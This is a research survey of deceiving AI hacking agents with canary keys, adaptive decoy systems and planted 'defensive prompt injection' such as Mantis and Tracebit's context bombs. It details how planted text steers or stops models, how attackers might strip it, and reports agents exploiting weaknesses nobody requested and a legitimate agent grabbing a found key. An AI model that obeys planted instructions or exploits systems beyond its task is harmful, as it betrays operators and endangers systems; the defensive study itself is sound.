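Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested whether a live agent takes bait when it could attack a real weakness, and whether the bait adds anything once the defender has fixed that weakness. Ghifiardi, an independent researcher, used small models on a local machine. The target was an imitation web service with made-up records. Its weakness was a debugging page that revealed a working key, which an attacker could use to export the records.

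In an exploratory run, Ghifiardi left the leak open and put decoys elsewhere, including a backup file with a canary key. A model with 9.7 billion parameters took the real key from the debugging page and exported the records in six requests, without touching any decoy. It did the same with another version of the decoys, but the two sessions had the same random seed and used the same number of tokens, so they count as one observation. They still show that bait can fail when an agent already has a working key, because it then has no reason to explore.

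Ghifiardi then moved the bait to where the leak had been and ran 60 sessions with a 4-billion-parameter model. The sessions came in sets of three, one for each setup, and each set shared a seed and a task.

| Setup | What the debugging page returned | Sessions with records exported | Sessions with the attacker cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A working key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened | A "not found" error | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
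| Hardened, with bait | A canary key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

An exact McNemar test compares two setups using only the sets in which their outcomes differed. The baseline and the setup with bait differed in all 20 sets, always in the same direction. If the defence had no effect, a result this one-sided would have a probability of 2 × 0.5²⁰, or about 2 in a million. The two hardened setups never differed, so the experiment provides no evidence that the bait prevented anything. Most studies of deception lack a hardened setup without bait, and in such a study the whole improvement would have been attributed to the bait.

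However, hardening had already cut exports to zero, so the bait had no successful attacks left to prevent. Ghifiardi's target had only one weakness. Bait might prevent more attacks on a system with several, because cutting an attacker off at the canary could stop it from finding the others.

The canary key exposed the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions, when the agent tried the key and the service blocked it. In the remaining session, the agent read the page, tried a credential that the service didn't recognise, and ran out of turns. With so few sessions, the 95% interval for the rate at which the agent tried the key is 76% to 99%. The agent's instructions named the pages to check, so the experiment shows that an agent will use a key directly in its path, but not that it would find one on its own.

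### Cutting off access after an alert

Ghifiardi also tested revocation on Google Cloud, using a fixed script and no AI model. The attacker logged in to a decoy service running OpenCanary, an open-source honeypot from Thinkst, and the decoy alerted the gateway in front of the real service. The gateway cut the attacker off within 13 milliseconds of the login being recorded. It refused the attacker's next export request, even though the attacker's token was still valid. The refusal came at most 303 milliseconds after the login began. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests.

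A canary can prevent harm here, because an attacker with working credentials has already got past the hardening. The measurement comes from one run in a small lab, so it shows that a fast response is possible but is weak evidence of typical speeds. The measured response was also far quicker than that of a hosted AWS token, which may take minutes.

Someone who could forge an alert might use automatic revocation to lock out a legitimate client. To prevent this, Ghifiardi's gateway accepted only alerts that had a valid signature, were no more than 30 seconds old, and that it had not already received. It also ignored addresses that clients claimed for themselves. Blocking by network address can still affect innocent users, since many people in one office may share an address.

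Revocation stops only the copy that used the bait. In an attack by a group of agents, the gateway cut off three of the five attackers 39 to 59 seconds after serving them the canary key. It then refused 58 more requests from them, but the other two kept their access. No agent exported any records, though Ghifiardi attributes this partly to the agents' mistakes, since all 90 export requests went to an address that didn't exist. When a defender faces several copies, an alert about one is a reason to look for the rest.

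Cox (2026), in *Context bombs*, presents another way to respond, by putting text in the canary to trigger the model's own safety refusal. Cox co-founded Tracebit, which sells such canaries.

### False alarms from legitimate agents

The case for canaries assumes that legitimate users never touch them. Zeltser notes that this assumption already fails for decoy links in documentation, because people click them and software that builds code or indexes documents fetches any link it finds. He suggests raising an alert only after a more deliberate action, such as submitting a login form.

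A company's own AI agents may be harder to keep away from bait. In one of Ghifiardi's group tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its prompt but still opened the debugging page, used the key it found there instead, and lost its access. In another test, with a different model, the legitimate agent saw the bait and left it alone. These are single runs, but they suggest that legitimate agents, like attackers, can tend to use whatever credential they find.

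Even a low rate of such mistakes would cause many false alarms at scale. If a company's agents ran 1,000 sessions a day and mistakenly used a decoy key in one session out of 1,000, the company would get about 365 false alarms a year. If a real intruder tripped a canary once a year, staff might well have stopped paying attention to the alerts by then.

The defender can reduce these alarms by telling its own agents what to avoid. Zeltser's decoy MCP entry, for instance, comes with a setting that stops the owner's agent from connecting to it. But an intruder who reads the same settings could learn which entry is fake. Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of bait as strong but inconclusive evidence and keeping the response limited and reversible. The gateway in the tests blocked one client for 15 minutes.

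Some alerts from a company's own agents are useful. Tracebit argues that they can reveal an agent that an employee installed without permission, or one that an attacker has hijacked. Agents may also misbehave even without an attacker. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* found that agents doing routine office tasks in a simulated company network sometimes exploited weaknesses nobody had asked them to look for. *Canaries in the Era of Generative AI* (Cox, 2025) suggests putting a decoy credential in an agent's instructions, along with an order never to use or reveal it. Any use of that credential would show that the agent had disobeyed or that its instructions had leaked.

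### Tokens that attackers can recognise

Software can identify some widely used canaries. Zeltser says that researchers have catalogued the fingerprints of tokens hosted by Thinkst. According to Grafana Labs, TruffleHog recognises the free AWS tokens without contacting Amazon, so testing them with TruffleHog raises no alert. The attacker at Grafana triggered an alert because the company had planted tokens that TruffleHog didn't recognise.

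If an AI agent's harness includes TruffleHog, the tool will identify canary keys for it, whatever the model learned in training. Rehearsals should therefore include the common secret-scanning tools, and the defender should drop any token that those tools identify as a canary.

For high-stakes uses, Zeltser recommends that defenders host their own tokens, or at least surround them with realistic material. Cox advises using several kinds of canary and updating them as the environment changes. Variety also helps when a person supervises the agent, as in some of the ARTEX attacks. A file called passwords.txt may catch the agent, but the operator could recognise it as bait and become more careful, so the defender also needs decoys that would fool a person.

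## Decoy systems that keep an agent busy

Unlike a canary token, which works after a single touch, a decoy system has to keep the agent busy, so that it spends time and money on something worthless while the defender responds. Some agents seem easy to keep busy, as GPT-OSS 120B was in the hacking challenges that contained decoys. But an agent that wastes an hour on a decoy can still attack the real system afterwards, unless someone has removed the agent or closed its way in.

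### Habits that keep an agent in a decoy

Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, describe 15 techniques for misleading attacking agents. They released a tool, CHeaT, that applies these techniques to files, web pages and other text an agent is likely to read. Most of the techniques exploit one or more of four tendencies in agents: trusting tool output, committing early to a path, losing important details in a crowded context, and pursuing familiar vulnerabilities.

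An agent's trust in tool output is its simplest weakness to exploit. An agent that reads a planted statement that a server has no vulnerabilities may write in its notes that it found none, and give up.

The researchers tested whether PentestGPT, an LLM-based penetration-testing agent, would stick to a path on a file server. One directory, private_docs, contained a chain of 250 nested directories. In 20 trials the agent consistently followed the chain to the bottom. The researchers also planted three files that each pointed to the next as the location of credentials, with the last pointing back to the first. GPT-4o could recognise the loop, but it followed it again to "double check". After three rounds the agent began to invent hidden files, and after eight it invented credentials.

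A crowded context slows an agent down and distracts it. In one test, researchers lured PentestGPT into listing more than 2,000 writable files. The list stayed in its history, and each later step took about 60 times as long. In another test, they filled the agent's task list with irrelevant entries but left one obviously valuable task, logging in with verified credentials. With about 60 extra entries, the agent chose the right task around 20% of the time, down from 100%.

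Agents tend to pursue familiar vulnerabilities, probably because their training text covers famous flaws many times. A fake note that a server runs OpenSSL 1.0.1 can lead an agent to try Heartbleed, a well-known flaw in that version, even if the server runs different software.

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues then tested the techniques in full attacks on 11 capture-the-flag machines, which are practice targets with deliberate weaknesses. PentestGPT, running on GPT-4o, attacked each machine three times without a defence and three times with ten planted items. It broke in on 14 of 33 attempts without the defence and on none with it. The paper reports this as a 100% success rate across the 11 machines, but the undefended agent never broke into four of them and went on to gain full control of only five. The result shows that the defence could stop a fairly weak attacker.

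### Why fixed lures stopped working

Newer models seem much harder to mislead in this way. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adapted 13 lures, mostly from CHeaT, and planted them together in 15 web applications from CVE-Bench, a collection of applications with known critical vulnerabilities. The attacker was a newer version of PentestGPT, run on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3. Each model attacked each application three times, and an application counted as exploited if at least one attempt succeeded. Of the 60 combinations of model and application, 29 ended in a successful exploit without the lures and 29 with them.

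Eight of the 13 lures produced no visible reaction. The agents ignored six of these because the lures were unrelated to the idea the agent was testing at the time, and the other two used garbled text, which the agents worked around. The agents checked the remaining five lures but dropped each after only one or two actions. For example, one lure advertised a user account with a weak password, and the agent looked at the list of users, found no such account and moved on.

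This isn't a direct repeat of the earlier test, because Wang, Zhao and colleagues changed the targets and put many of the lures in web page comments. They were also presenting a competing system. Still, the quick checks suggest that any fixed lure could share the weakness of having nothing more to offer an agent that follows it up.

### Decoys that grow during an attack

AgentSnare, the competing system, creates the follow-up evidence as the agent looks for it. A proxy in front of the real application adds hints about a maintenance login to page comments, response headers and similar places. The login leads to a simulated computer. When the agent opens a file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model generates contents that fit the agent's earlier actions and suggest something else to investigate.

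When the agent opens a configuration file, the model might propose a database address and the name of a deployment account. A separate program checks the proposal against a record of everything the decoy has already shown, rejects contradictions, and stores the new facts. If the agent later looks for the database or opens the file again, the program answers from the record without calling the model. The design relies on the agent staying committed to a promising path, and lets the decoy pass the quick checks that exposed the fixed lures.

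With AgentSnare in place, the four models exploited none of the 60 combinations in 180 runs. They directed about half of their tool calls at the decoy. They claimed to have completed the task 724 times, and 648 of those claims relied on evidence from the decoy. The models exploited 19 combinations when the same fake login led to Cowrie, a widely used open-source honeypot with a prepared file system, and 13 when it led to HoneyLLMd, which uses an LLM to adapt its replies.

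These results mostly reflect Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.3, which accounted for 24 of the 29 exploits made without the defense. Each attack was limited to 200 tool calls, and the real application remained open throughout. An agent with more tool calls might have returned to it, and so might an operator who noticed that the agent's evidence was false.

*AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) puts the decoy inside the web application, as a fake endpoint that ordinary users have no reason to visit. An LLM writes replies that fit the agent's earlier requests and the real application's behaviour. As the agent keeps probing, the replies contain stronger signs of a weakness. Once the agent seems committed, the endpoint requests an API key, to try to get the agent to fetch one from the attacker's machine and send it.

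Wang, Yu and Sun tested eight agents with two models each, three times per combination, for 48 runs in each setup. The agents stole a hidden value through the application's real flaw in 46 runs without a defence and in 38 with AgentTrap. The decoy also captured an API key in nine runs. Five of the eight prevented thefts involved two agents, CAI and PentestAgent, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Four of the other agents succeeded in all 24 of their runs with AgentTrap. AgentTrap may work well against a few agents and have no effect on many others, though three runs per combination are too few to be sure.

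### Moving the attacker to a copy

The Gingerbread House system built by Roh and colleagues needs the attacking agent to make only one mistake. Before any attack, an LLM agent reads the application's source code and lists up to ten places where an attack is likely. A second agent uses the list to plan fake pages, endpoints and credentials. During an attack, a router written in ordinary fixed code follows the plan, so the defence makes no LLM calls.

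The router classifies each client as normal, suspect or a confirmed attacker. A client becomes suspect if it sends a request that looks like an attack, or a burst of requests for missing pages. It becomes a confirmed attacker if it uses a fake credential, opens a decoy or attacks one of the predicted weak spots. The router then sends every new request from that client to a "shadow", a copy of the application with its own network, storage and fake secret.

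Against ARTEX, this arrangement cut compromises of the real application from 20 of 40 tasks to none. Nine of the 40 tasks had no valid run with the static plan, mostly because ARTEX used a web tool that the test rules prohibited, but the invalid runs didn't compromise the target either. On 20 tasks not used in the design, compromises fell from 15 to none. ARTEX's exploit worked on the copy in 26 of the 60 defended tasks, so the defence often redirected a working exploit rather than blocking it.

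The router usually acted early, after a median of five or six requests. In 28 of the 51 valid runs, it recognised ARTEX from an attack on a predicted weak spot, without needing bait. The missing comparison with simple blocking therefore matters more, since a router that can recognise an attacker could also refuse its requests. The bait helped when the prediction was wrong. On 15 of the tasks that ARTEX had compromised without a defence, the plan missed the vulnerable code six times, but the router still caught ARTEX each time through a decoy or an attack elsewhere. In one of those cases, it caught ARTEX only after ARTEX had sent 31,409 requests, which by luck went to an address that didn't exist.

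The router also has to keep track of which client is the attacker. In the experiments, each attacker had its own entrance, so the router never had to tell clients apart. On a real site, an attacker who changed address or session would start again as a new client. A customer wrongly confirmed as an attacker would stay in the fake application, because the router never moves anyone back. The router marked a harmless crawler that followed links on the site as suspect in 2 of 117 runs and never confirmed it as an attacker, but the crawler didn't log in, search or upload files as customers do.

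### A fixed plan or live adaptation

| System | Attackers | Runs per setup | Measure | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHeaT | PentestGPT on GPT-4o | 33 | Break-ins | 14 of 33 | 0 of 33 |
| AgentSnare | PentestGPT on four models | 180 | Combinations exploited at least once in three runs | 29 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| AgentTrap | Eight agents, two models each | 48 | Hidden value stolen through the real flaw | 46 of 48 | 38 of 48 |
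| Gingerbread House, fixed plan | Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | Real application compromised | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Gingerbread House, fixed plan | ARTEX on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, original tasks | 40 | Real application compromised | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Gingerbread House, fixed plan | ARTEX on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, new tasks | 20 | Real application compromised | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The targets, attackers and time limits differ too much to rank the systems from the table. Still, the results raise the question of why fixed lures failed in the AgentSnare test while a fixed plan worked so well in the Gingerbread House.

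Roh and colleagues also tested a fuller version of their system, in which an LLM added decoys during the attack and the router had stricter rules. Opus 4.8 compromised one of 40 applications under this version, compared with five under the fixed plan and 26 without a defence. The fixed plan alone accounted for 21 of the net reduction of 25, and the remaining difference could be due to chance (p = 0.22). Against ARTEX, the fixed plan had already reduced compromises to zero.

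The LLM could do little to prevent compromises because it started only after the router had moved the attacker to the copy. It might be more useful for feeding the attacker false results. In 51 pairs of runs, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine 17 times with the fuller version and 10 times with the fixed plan, though chance could explain that gap too.

The adaptive designs did better in the other two studies. Wang, Yu and Sun tested a version of their trap with a single fixed reply, and the agents stole the hidden value in 44 of 48 runs. There were 43 thefts with a version that generated its replies but asked for the key after three interactions regardless of how the agent behaved, and 38 with the full AgentTrap.

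Wang, Zhao and colleagues removed parts of AgentSnare and tested each version on the 15 applications, using a different attacking model that had exploited six of them without a defence. When GPT-6 Luna, a larger general-purpose model, wrote the replies with no stored record of the decoy, the attacker exploited four. It exploited one when the record was added, and none against the complete AgentSnare. These differences suggest that consistency helps, but they rest on few applications, and even the difference between four and none has a p-value of 0.125 in an exact McNemar test.

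The router probably explains why the studies seem to disagree. AgentSnare and AgentTrap leave the real application open, so the decoy has to remain more attractive than the target at every step. In the Gingerbread House, the agent loses access to the real application after one mistake, and nothing that happens in the copy can restore it. No team has tested the systems against each other, but a defender who can reliably identify and redirect a client has good reason to start with a fixed plan. Live adaptation makes more sense where the attacker can move freely between real and decoy systems.

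The fixed plan is also cheaper. Planning took a median of 7 to 16 minutes and cost $2.00 to $2.40 per application, depending on the setup, and the defender pays this only once. The live LLM added about $1.80 to $1.90 per attack. An attacker could drive up the defender's bill by running many sessions at once. Wang, Zhao and colleagues estimate that running AgentSnare on frontier models would cost $81 to $485 an hour against 32 simultaneous attackers. To avoid these fees, they run a small model on one graphics card, where it answers each command in about 160 milliseconds.

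### Delaying an attack and stopping it

A delay prevents harm only if the defender removes the intruder before the delay ends. Tracebit, which sells decoys, measured delay, cost and success in 773 test attacks on an AWS environment in October 2026. It tested seven models against nine kinds of decoy, used separately and together.

One decoy drew agents into cracking several stages of encryption. GLM 5.3 took an average of 4.0 minutes to reach its first objective, such as reading protected data, when the environment contained only ordinary canaries, and 31.2 minutes with the encryption decoy. It reached an objective in all ten runs under each condition. The delay would let a security team that needs 20 minutes to respond act in time against the average attack, but a team that doesn't see the alert until the next morning would still lose the data.

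With all nine decoys in place, agents reached at least one objective in 13 of 70 runs, compared with 70 of 71 with canaries alone. GPT-5.6 Cyber and the models from Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek reached none in 40 runs combined. Opus succeeded in three of ten runs, GLM in two, and OpenAI's Astra in eight.

One decoy, a fake security report that labelled the real targets as canaries, could produce most of this effect for the four models that failed completely. With that decoy alone, they reached an objective in 2 of 40 runs, down from 39 of 40. Some agents acted on the warning and became too cautious, stopping early and leaving the weaknesses untouched, whereas the encryption decoy kept agents working.

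Tracebit also says that the decoys raised the cost per completed objective 23-fold across six models, from $1.33 to $31.10. But the average cost per run was only 1.6 to 3.9 times as high. Most of the 23-fold increase comes from runs that cost money but reached no objective, so the figure combines higher spending with prevention. Astra's average cost per run rose from $5.55 to $21.77 and its runs lasted 81 minutes instead of 9, but it still usually reached an objective. An extra $16 would deter few attackers who want valuable data.

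Tracebit acknowledges that some attackers have plenty of time and money and can run attempts in parallel. If Opus succeeds in 30% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes five has an 83% chance of at least one success. The success rate per attempt can therefore make the defence look stronger than it would be against a persistent attacker.

Test limits can also make a delay look like prevention. Tracebit stopped each run after two hours, so an agent that would have succeeded in the third hour counts as a failure. The study used one environment with roughly ten runs per model and setup, and it excluded refusals, provider blocks and technical failures. If a model never succeeded in ten runs, the Wilson interval for its true success rate still extends to about 28%.

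### Realism and upkeep

Small inconsistencies can give a decoy away. In tests by Roh and colleagues, ARTEX noticed that a fake debugging page returned the same secret for every request, even one about a closed port. Links to the decoys in the fixed plan also carried a setting whose name contained "artex", and this name appeared in the records of 40 of 58 runs. AgentSnare's proxy is designed more carefully. It copies the real server's version details and gives decoy files dates from several weeks earlier.

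Realism matters more when an agent is looking for traps, since it may skip any machine it suspects, as Pasquini and colleagues note. Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested AgentSnare against Rouxii, the agent that checks for honeypots, running on GPT-5.4. Rouxii exploited three applications when they had no defence and none when AgentSnare protected them. But it was more careful about what it reported than PentestGPT on the same model, relying on decoy evidence for 78% of its claims to have finished, compared with 97% for PentestGPT.

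A decoy can also break unnoticed because it has no legitimate users to report the problem. Roh and colleagues found that a missing software module had silently dropped the decoy pages from the plans for one of their experiments, and they had to recheck those plans before the defended runs they report. They also required every decoy address to be unused on the real site, but four applications already responded at every planned address. An update to the real application could add a page at a decoy's address, so a defender would need to repeat this check after each update.

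Tracebit expects its research to end up in the training data of new models before long, and says that keeping deception effective will take constant testing. Tracebit has a commercial interest in saying this, but lures adapted from CHeaT failed about a year after CHeaT was published, which suggests the claim has merit. A defender can repeat the rehearsals with each major model release and retire the decoys that agents now dismiss after one or two checks.

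### When a decoy becomes a foothold

An agent that breaks into a decoy may gain control of a working machine. Many of ARTEX's successful exploits in the Gingerbread House gave it control of the copy. If the copy had held real credentials or a connection to the company's network, the attacker would have had a base for further attacks. Roh and colleagues isolated each copy, but its container names still differed from those of the real application, and in seven runs attackers who could run commands could see those names.

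AgentSnare avoids part of this danger because the agent's commands change only the records of a simulated computer. But its model receives a description of the real server and reads text that the attacker writes, so a badly designed version might reveal real information. AgentSnare checks each invented reply for real secrets before sending it. AgentTrap's LLM also uses information about the running application, so it needs the same precaution.

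The software that supervises the decoys can also have weaknesses. Ghifiardi found that a specially written web address could make the monitoring hub in one experiment pass requests to other internal machines. The hub's network settings also failed to block outgoing connections reliably. Ghifiardi fixed both problems, but on Google Cloud the hub could still look up public domain names, which intruders can use to smuggle data out. Blocking these lookups requires a rule on the host machine, outside the decoy's containers. In the separate revocation test, Ghifiardi limited the potential damage by giving the cloud machine no service account, so an intruder who took it over would have found no cloud credentials there.

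## Instructions planted for the attacking agent to read

Most decoys mislead an agent with false information, such as a fake password or an invented server. A defender can also plant an instruction and hope the agent obeys it. Researchers call this defensive prompt injection, after the attack in which someone hides commands in a web page or email that an AI assistant will read. In recent tests, some planted text has stopped strong models partway through an attack, while other text has failed every time, even against one of the same models.

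### Why a model may obey text it finds

When an attacking agent reads a decoy file, the text enters the same context as the operator's instructions, and the model's next action depends on all of it. The harness usually labels tool output, and developers train models to give it less authority than the operator's instructions. But the model has to interpret the label as it does any other text, and nothing outside the model forces it to treat the file as data.

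*Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (Heckel, 2024), a Cambridge master's thesis, likens prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and a poorly written program runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, but LLMs have no such separation. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may therefore never have a comparable fix, and that the best anyone can do is make it less likely or less harmful (Help Net Security, *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found*).

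Defenders have planted text with four aims:

- **Making the agent reveal itself.** The agent might show that it is an LLM, as in a honeypot run by Palisade Research, or name its model.
- **Diverting the agent.** The text sends it away from the real target and into a decoy.
- **Stopping the agent.** The text causes the model to refuse to continue.
- **Striking back at the operator.** The agent runs a command that gives the defender access to the attacker's machine.

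Planted text can get an agent to name its model, enter a decoy or open its own machine to the defender only if the agent follows the instructions. Stopping the agent may not require it to follow them, because text that triggers a refusal can work even when the agent knows that someone planted it.

### Mantis

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presented Mantis, one of the first systems of this kind. Mantis runs decoy services next to the real ones, such as a file server that accepts anonymous logins or a login page with a simple flaw. It sends its planted text only after the agent has broken into a decoy, so ordinary visitors are unlikely to receive it. Formatting codes hide the text from a person looking at the page or terminal, but the model still reads it in the raw output.

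The timing also made the agents easier to steer. Presenting the next command as the last step of a successful break-in worked better than telling the agent to ignore its earlier instructions.

Mantis used planted text either to stall an agent in a fake file system with endless directories or to get it to run a program that gave the defender control of the attacker's machine. Agents often rejected openly malicious commands, so the researchers had them download the program and run it without reading it.

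Three agents, running mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attacked three very easy practice machines. In the main tests they captured the hidden flag in 134 of 150 runs without a defence and in 11 of 450 with Mantis. They also carried out the planted instructions about 95% of the time. Most of Mantis's failures happened because the agent gave up on the decoy before receiving any text.

The researchers didn't test the decoys without the planted text, so the decoys alone may account for some of the drop in captured flags. The strike-back results are clearer evidence that the text worked, since the agents had no other reason to open their own machines to the defender.

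In the stalling mode, the attacker's costs also depended on the harness. The fake file system could return thousands of directory names at each step. One harness fed recent output back to the model in full, which made the attack expensive. Another summarised the output first, and a third cut it off at a fixed length, so attacks using either of these cost less.

The paper's 2024 success rates are a poor guide to current models, which developers have since trained to resist injections. A version of the paper is due to appear at AISec 2026, a workshop on AI and security.

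### Appeals, commands and fake exploits

Heckel worked on the same idea independently in 2024. He put the text in the banner of a decoy SSH server. A banner is the short message that a remote-login service sends to anyone who connects. Network scans collect banners, so an agent could read the text before attacking anything.

He tried three kinds of text on GPT-4o, Llama 405B and Mistral Large 2. He tested each kind on each model three times without a warning, and three times after a warning that scan results might contain an injection.

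| Planted text | Successes without a warning | Successes with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| An appeal to stop the attack | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| A direct command | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| A pointer to a fake exploit | 6.5 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

The half point comes from Heckel's score of 1.5 out of 3 for Llama. Llama tended to inspect the fake exploit after downloading it, and ran out of steps before executing it. Once warned, GPT-4o resisted the direct command every time but still ran the fake exploit in all three trials. With so few trials, the table can show only large differences.

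The appeals failed because the agents noticed the odd banner and moved on to another service. Heckel had also tried longer warnings that the attack was illegal and immoral, and had used software to optimise the wording, but neither worked. He concluded that triggering a model's safeguards was a poor strategy, especially because attackers can remove them from a model they have downloaded.

### Context bombs

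Two years later, Tracebit got much better results from safeguards by using different topics. Its context bombs are short texts about a topic that the model or its provider won't discuss. Cox largely avoided hacking as a topic, reasoning that an agent that gets far enough to find the text is plainly willing to hack. Sensitive biology worked best against the Western models, and Chinese-language texts on politically sensitive topics worked best against Chinese models from Chinese providers.

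Malware authors had used a similar trick to make AI analysis tools refuse to examine their code. Cox wanted to adapt it because he thought the eight-minute lead from ordinary canaries was uncomfortably short for containing an attack.

A text that makes a model refuse in a short prompt usually fails in the middle of an attack, when the context already holds tens of thousands of tokens. To find more effective texts, Tracebit ran agents on routine administration tasks in a small simulated cloud environment and planted candidate texts where the agents would find them. It discarded most of the candidates and put the best ones through a full test.

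The full test used an AWS account with about 300 resources and ten possible attack paths. Each agent started with a low-privileged user's credentials and instructions to explore everything, do as much as possible without causing damage, and stay stealthy where it could. Tracebit compared a clean account with one that was identical except for a single decoy secret containing a context bomb. It scored 152 runs by five models.

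| Model | Measure | Clean runs | Runs with a context bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Full administrator access | 93% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Full administrator access | 64% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | At least one attack path | 90% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | At least one attack path | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | At least one attack path | 80% | 22% |
| All five models | Full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
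| All five models | At least one attack path | 91% | 15% |

Cox highlights different measures for different models, so the rows can't be used to rank the models. The bomb was most effective against serious attacks, probably because an agent has to explore widely to gain administrator access and will likely read the decoy along the way. Some agents finished a smaller attack first, but every run with a bomb that completed an attack path also set off the canary's alert.

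The clean account had no canaries, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the text from the effect of adding a decoy. The decoy alone probably had little effect, since ordinary canaries barely hindered the agents in Tracebit's later tests.

The exact percentages are less certain than the overall effect. If Tracebit divided the 152 runs evenly, each model had about 15 in each condition, and no successes in 15 runs would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 20%. The published texts are the ones that passed the full test, and Cox doesn't say whether the reported runs were separate from the runs used to choose them. If they weren't, the results probably overstate how well the context bombs work. Tracebit now offers context bombs in its product, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

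### Trained refusals and provider filters

A context bomb can work in two ways. The model may have learned in training to refuse the topic, in which case the refusal is in the weights and every copy has it. Or the provider may run a separate filter that ends the session when it detects forbidden text. Cox describes both. An illustration in his report shows a DeepSeek run ending with the message "Content Exists Risk", which looks like an error from DeepSeek's service rather than the model's own output.

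The difference matters to a defender relying on fixed weights. A provider can change its filter overnight without changing the model, and a bomb that worked in testing would then fail. An attacker can also avoid the filter by running an open model on their own machines. Cox's tests don't show how well the bombs would work in that case, because he reached the Chinese models through Chinese providers.

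Tracebit also didn't test "abliterated" models, whose users have altered the weights to remove trained refusals. Schneier (2026), in *Prompt Injections for Defense*, points out that a context bomb works only on a model with safeguards, and expects more attackers to use local models without them. The ARTEX framework already accepts such models. Attackers who use them may have to settle for a weaker model, but Tracebit hasn't measured how well abliterated models attack.

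### Asking an agent for its name

The clearest failure of planted text appears in *Say Shibboleth*. Two of its authors, Pasquini and Ateniese, had helped to invent the technique and wrote the Mantis paper with a third researcher. Pasquini and colleagues compared an injection with a request built into a protocol, the set of rules that two programs follow to communicate. Both the injection and the request asked the agent which model it ran on.

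The target was an MCP server holding deployment keys. In one version, callers had to fill in a field for their model name before the server would open a session. In two others, the session opened without this field, but the server's instructions and tool description contained an injection, written as if by the user, with a request that the agent report its model to a separate address. In one of these two, the injection addressed the agent by another model's name. A fourth version had neither the required field nor the injection. Each of five models attacked each version three times, for 60 runs in total.

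The protocol request obtained the true model name in 14 of 15 runs, while the injection obtained it in none of 30. The agents often acted on the injection, sending 27 reports to the address, but these were empty, contained a placeholder, or repeated the false name the injection had supplied. A defender might still have learned from them that the caller was an LLM, though not which one.

The injection also exposed the honeypot in some runs. Excluding runs spoiled by the machine's name, there were 21 injection runs. The agent recognised the injection during the attack in all of them, and in 12 it then called the target a honeypot or trap because of the injection. The agents kept attacking but told their operator what they had found, and one recommended warning other agents about the address. No agent treated the protocol request as hostile during the attack.

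The researchers were promoting protocol requests as an alternative to injections, and they tested only one injection, copied word for word from the public benchmark AgentDojo. Models may have seen that wording in training, so the result doesn't rule out success with new wording. The researchers believe a better injection would resemble their protocol request, with no command addressed to the model, but they didn't test this.

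### Why the two results can both be right

Tracebit screened many candidate texts against live agents and adapted the topic to each group of models, while Pasquini and colleagues used one published injection on every model. A defender would expect the screened text to do better.

The injection was meant to make the agent send a true answer, but an agent that recognised the trick could send a false one. A context bomb was meant to make the agent stop, and recognising the trick gives the agent no obvious way to avoid that. The forbidden text is already in its context, where a provider's filter can detect it and the model may refuse to continue.

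Both studies tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. It never gave its name in response to the injection, but the share of its runs with a successful attack path fell from 100% to 13% when Tracebit planted a context bomb. The studies used different harnesses and targets, but the contrast suggests that newer models alone don't explain why the results disagree.

The results for Claude Opus 4.8 also suggest that a model can be good at ignoring planted commands and still stop when it reads a forbidden topic. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports a benchmark in which an injection succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 0.5% of cases on a single attempt and 5.5% within 15 attempts. Yet the same model never gained administrator access in Tracebit's runs with a bomb.

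On the same benchmark, Opus 5 was more resistant still, at 0.2% and 2.0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rate within 15 attempts was 20%. An injection that asks for a name or a command may therefore have a reasonable chance of working against some models and almost none against others. A defender also can't count on 15 attempts, because a failed attempt may expose the honeypot.

### How attackers can filter planted text

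An attacker who knows about planted text can tell the agent to distrust anything it reads on the target. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) describes a public challenge to extract secrets from an assistant by email. The assistant ran on Opus 4.6 and had instructions never to reveal credentials or run commands because of an email. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded, so an attacker using a strong model might get similar protection from a few lines of instructions.

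An attacking agent can't distrust everything it reads, though. A file that explains how staff log in to a database is useful to an intruder because it contains instructions. An agent that ignores all such text will miss real opportunities, but a defender can try to imitate any instructions the agent is willing to follow.

An automated search might also find wording that gets past a model's defences. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its injections over hundreds of rounds based on the model's responses. In more than 20,000 attacks, it eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. The experiment tested attempts to steal secrets from ordinary AI applications, but a defender with a copy of the attacking agent's frozen model could run the same kind of search in private and plant only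 the wording that worked.

The only defence that held in that experiment was ordinary code that checked the model's replies before sending them. It allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. An attacker could similarly have the harness check each command before running it and block any that would download a program from the target. This would help against Mantis's strike-back mode but not against a context bomb, which can stop the model before it writes another command.

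The harness can block a context bomb only by removing the text before the model or provider reads it. A commenter on Schneier's post about context bombs predicted that attackers would notice the stopped runs, read their logs and add filters. Tracebit has published its texts on GitHub, so attackers can easily search for those exact strings. Defenders can vary the wording or encode it. In Cox's early tests, bombs encoded in base64, a simple encoding, still worked about 90% of the time against models that readily decode it. But a filter can decode base64 too, so using it makes the attacker's work only slightly harder.

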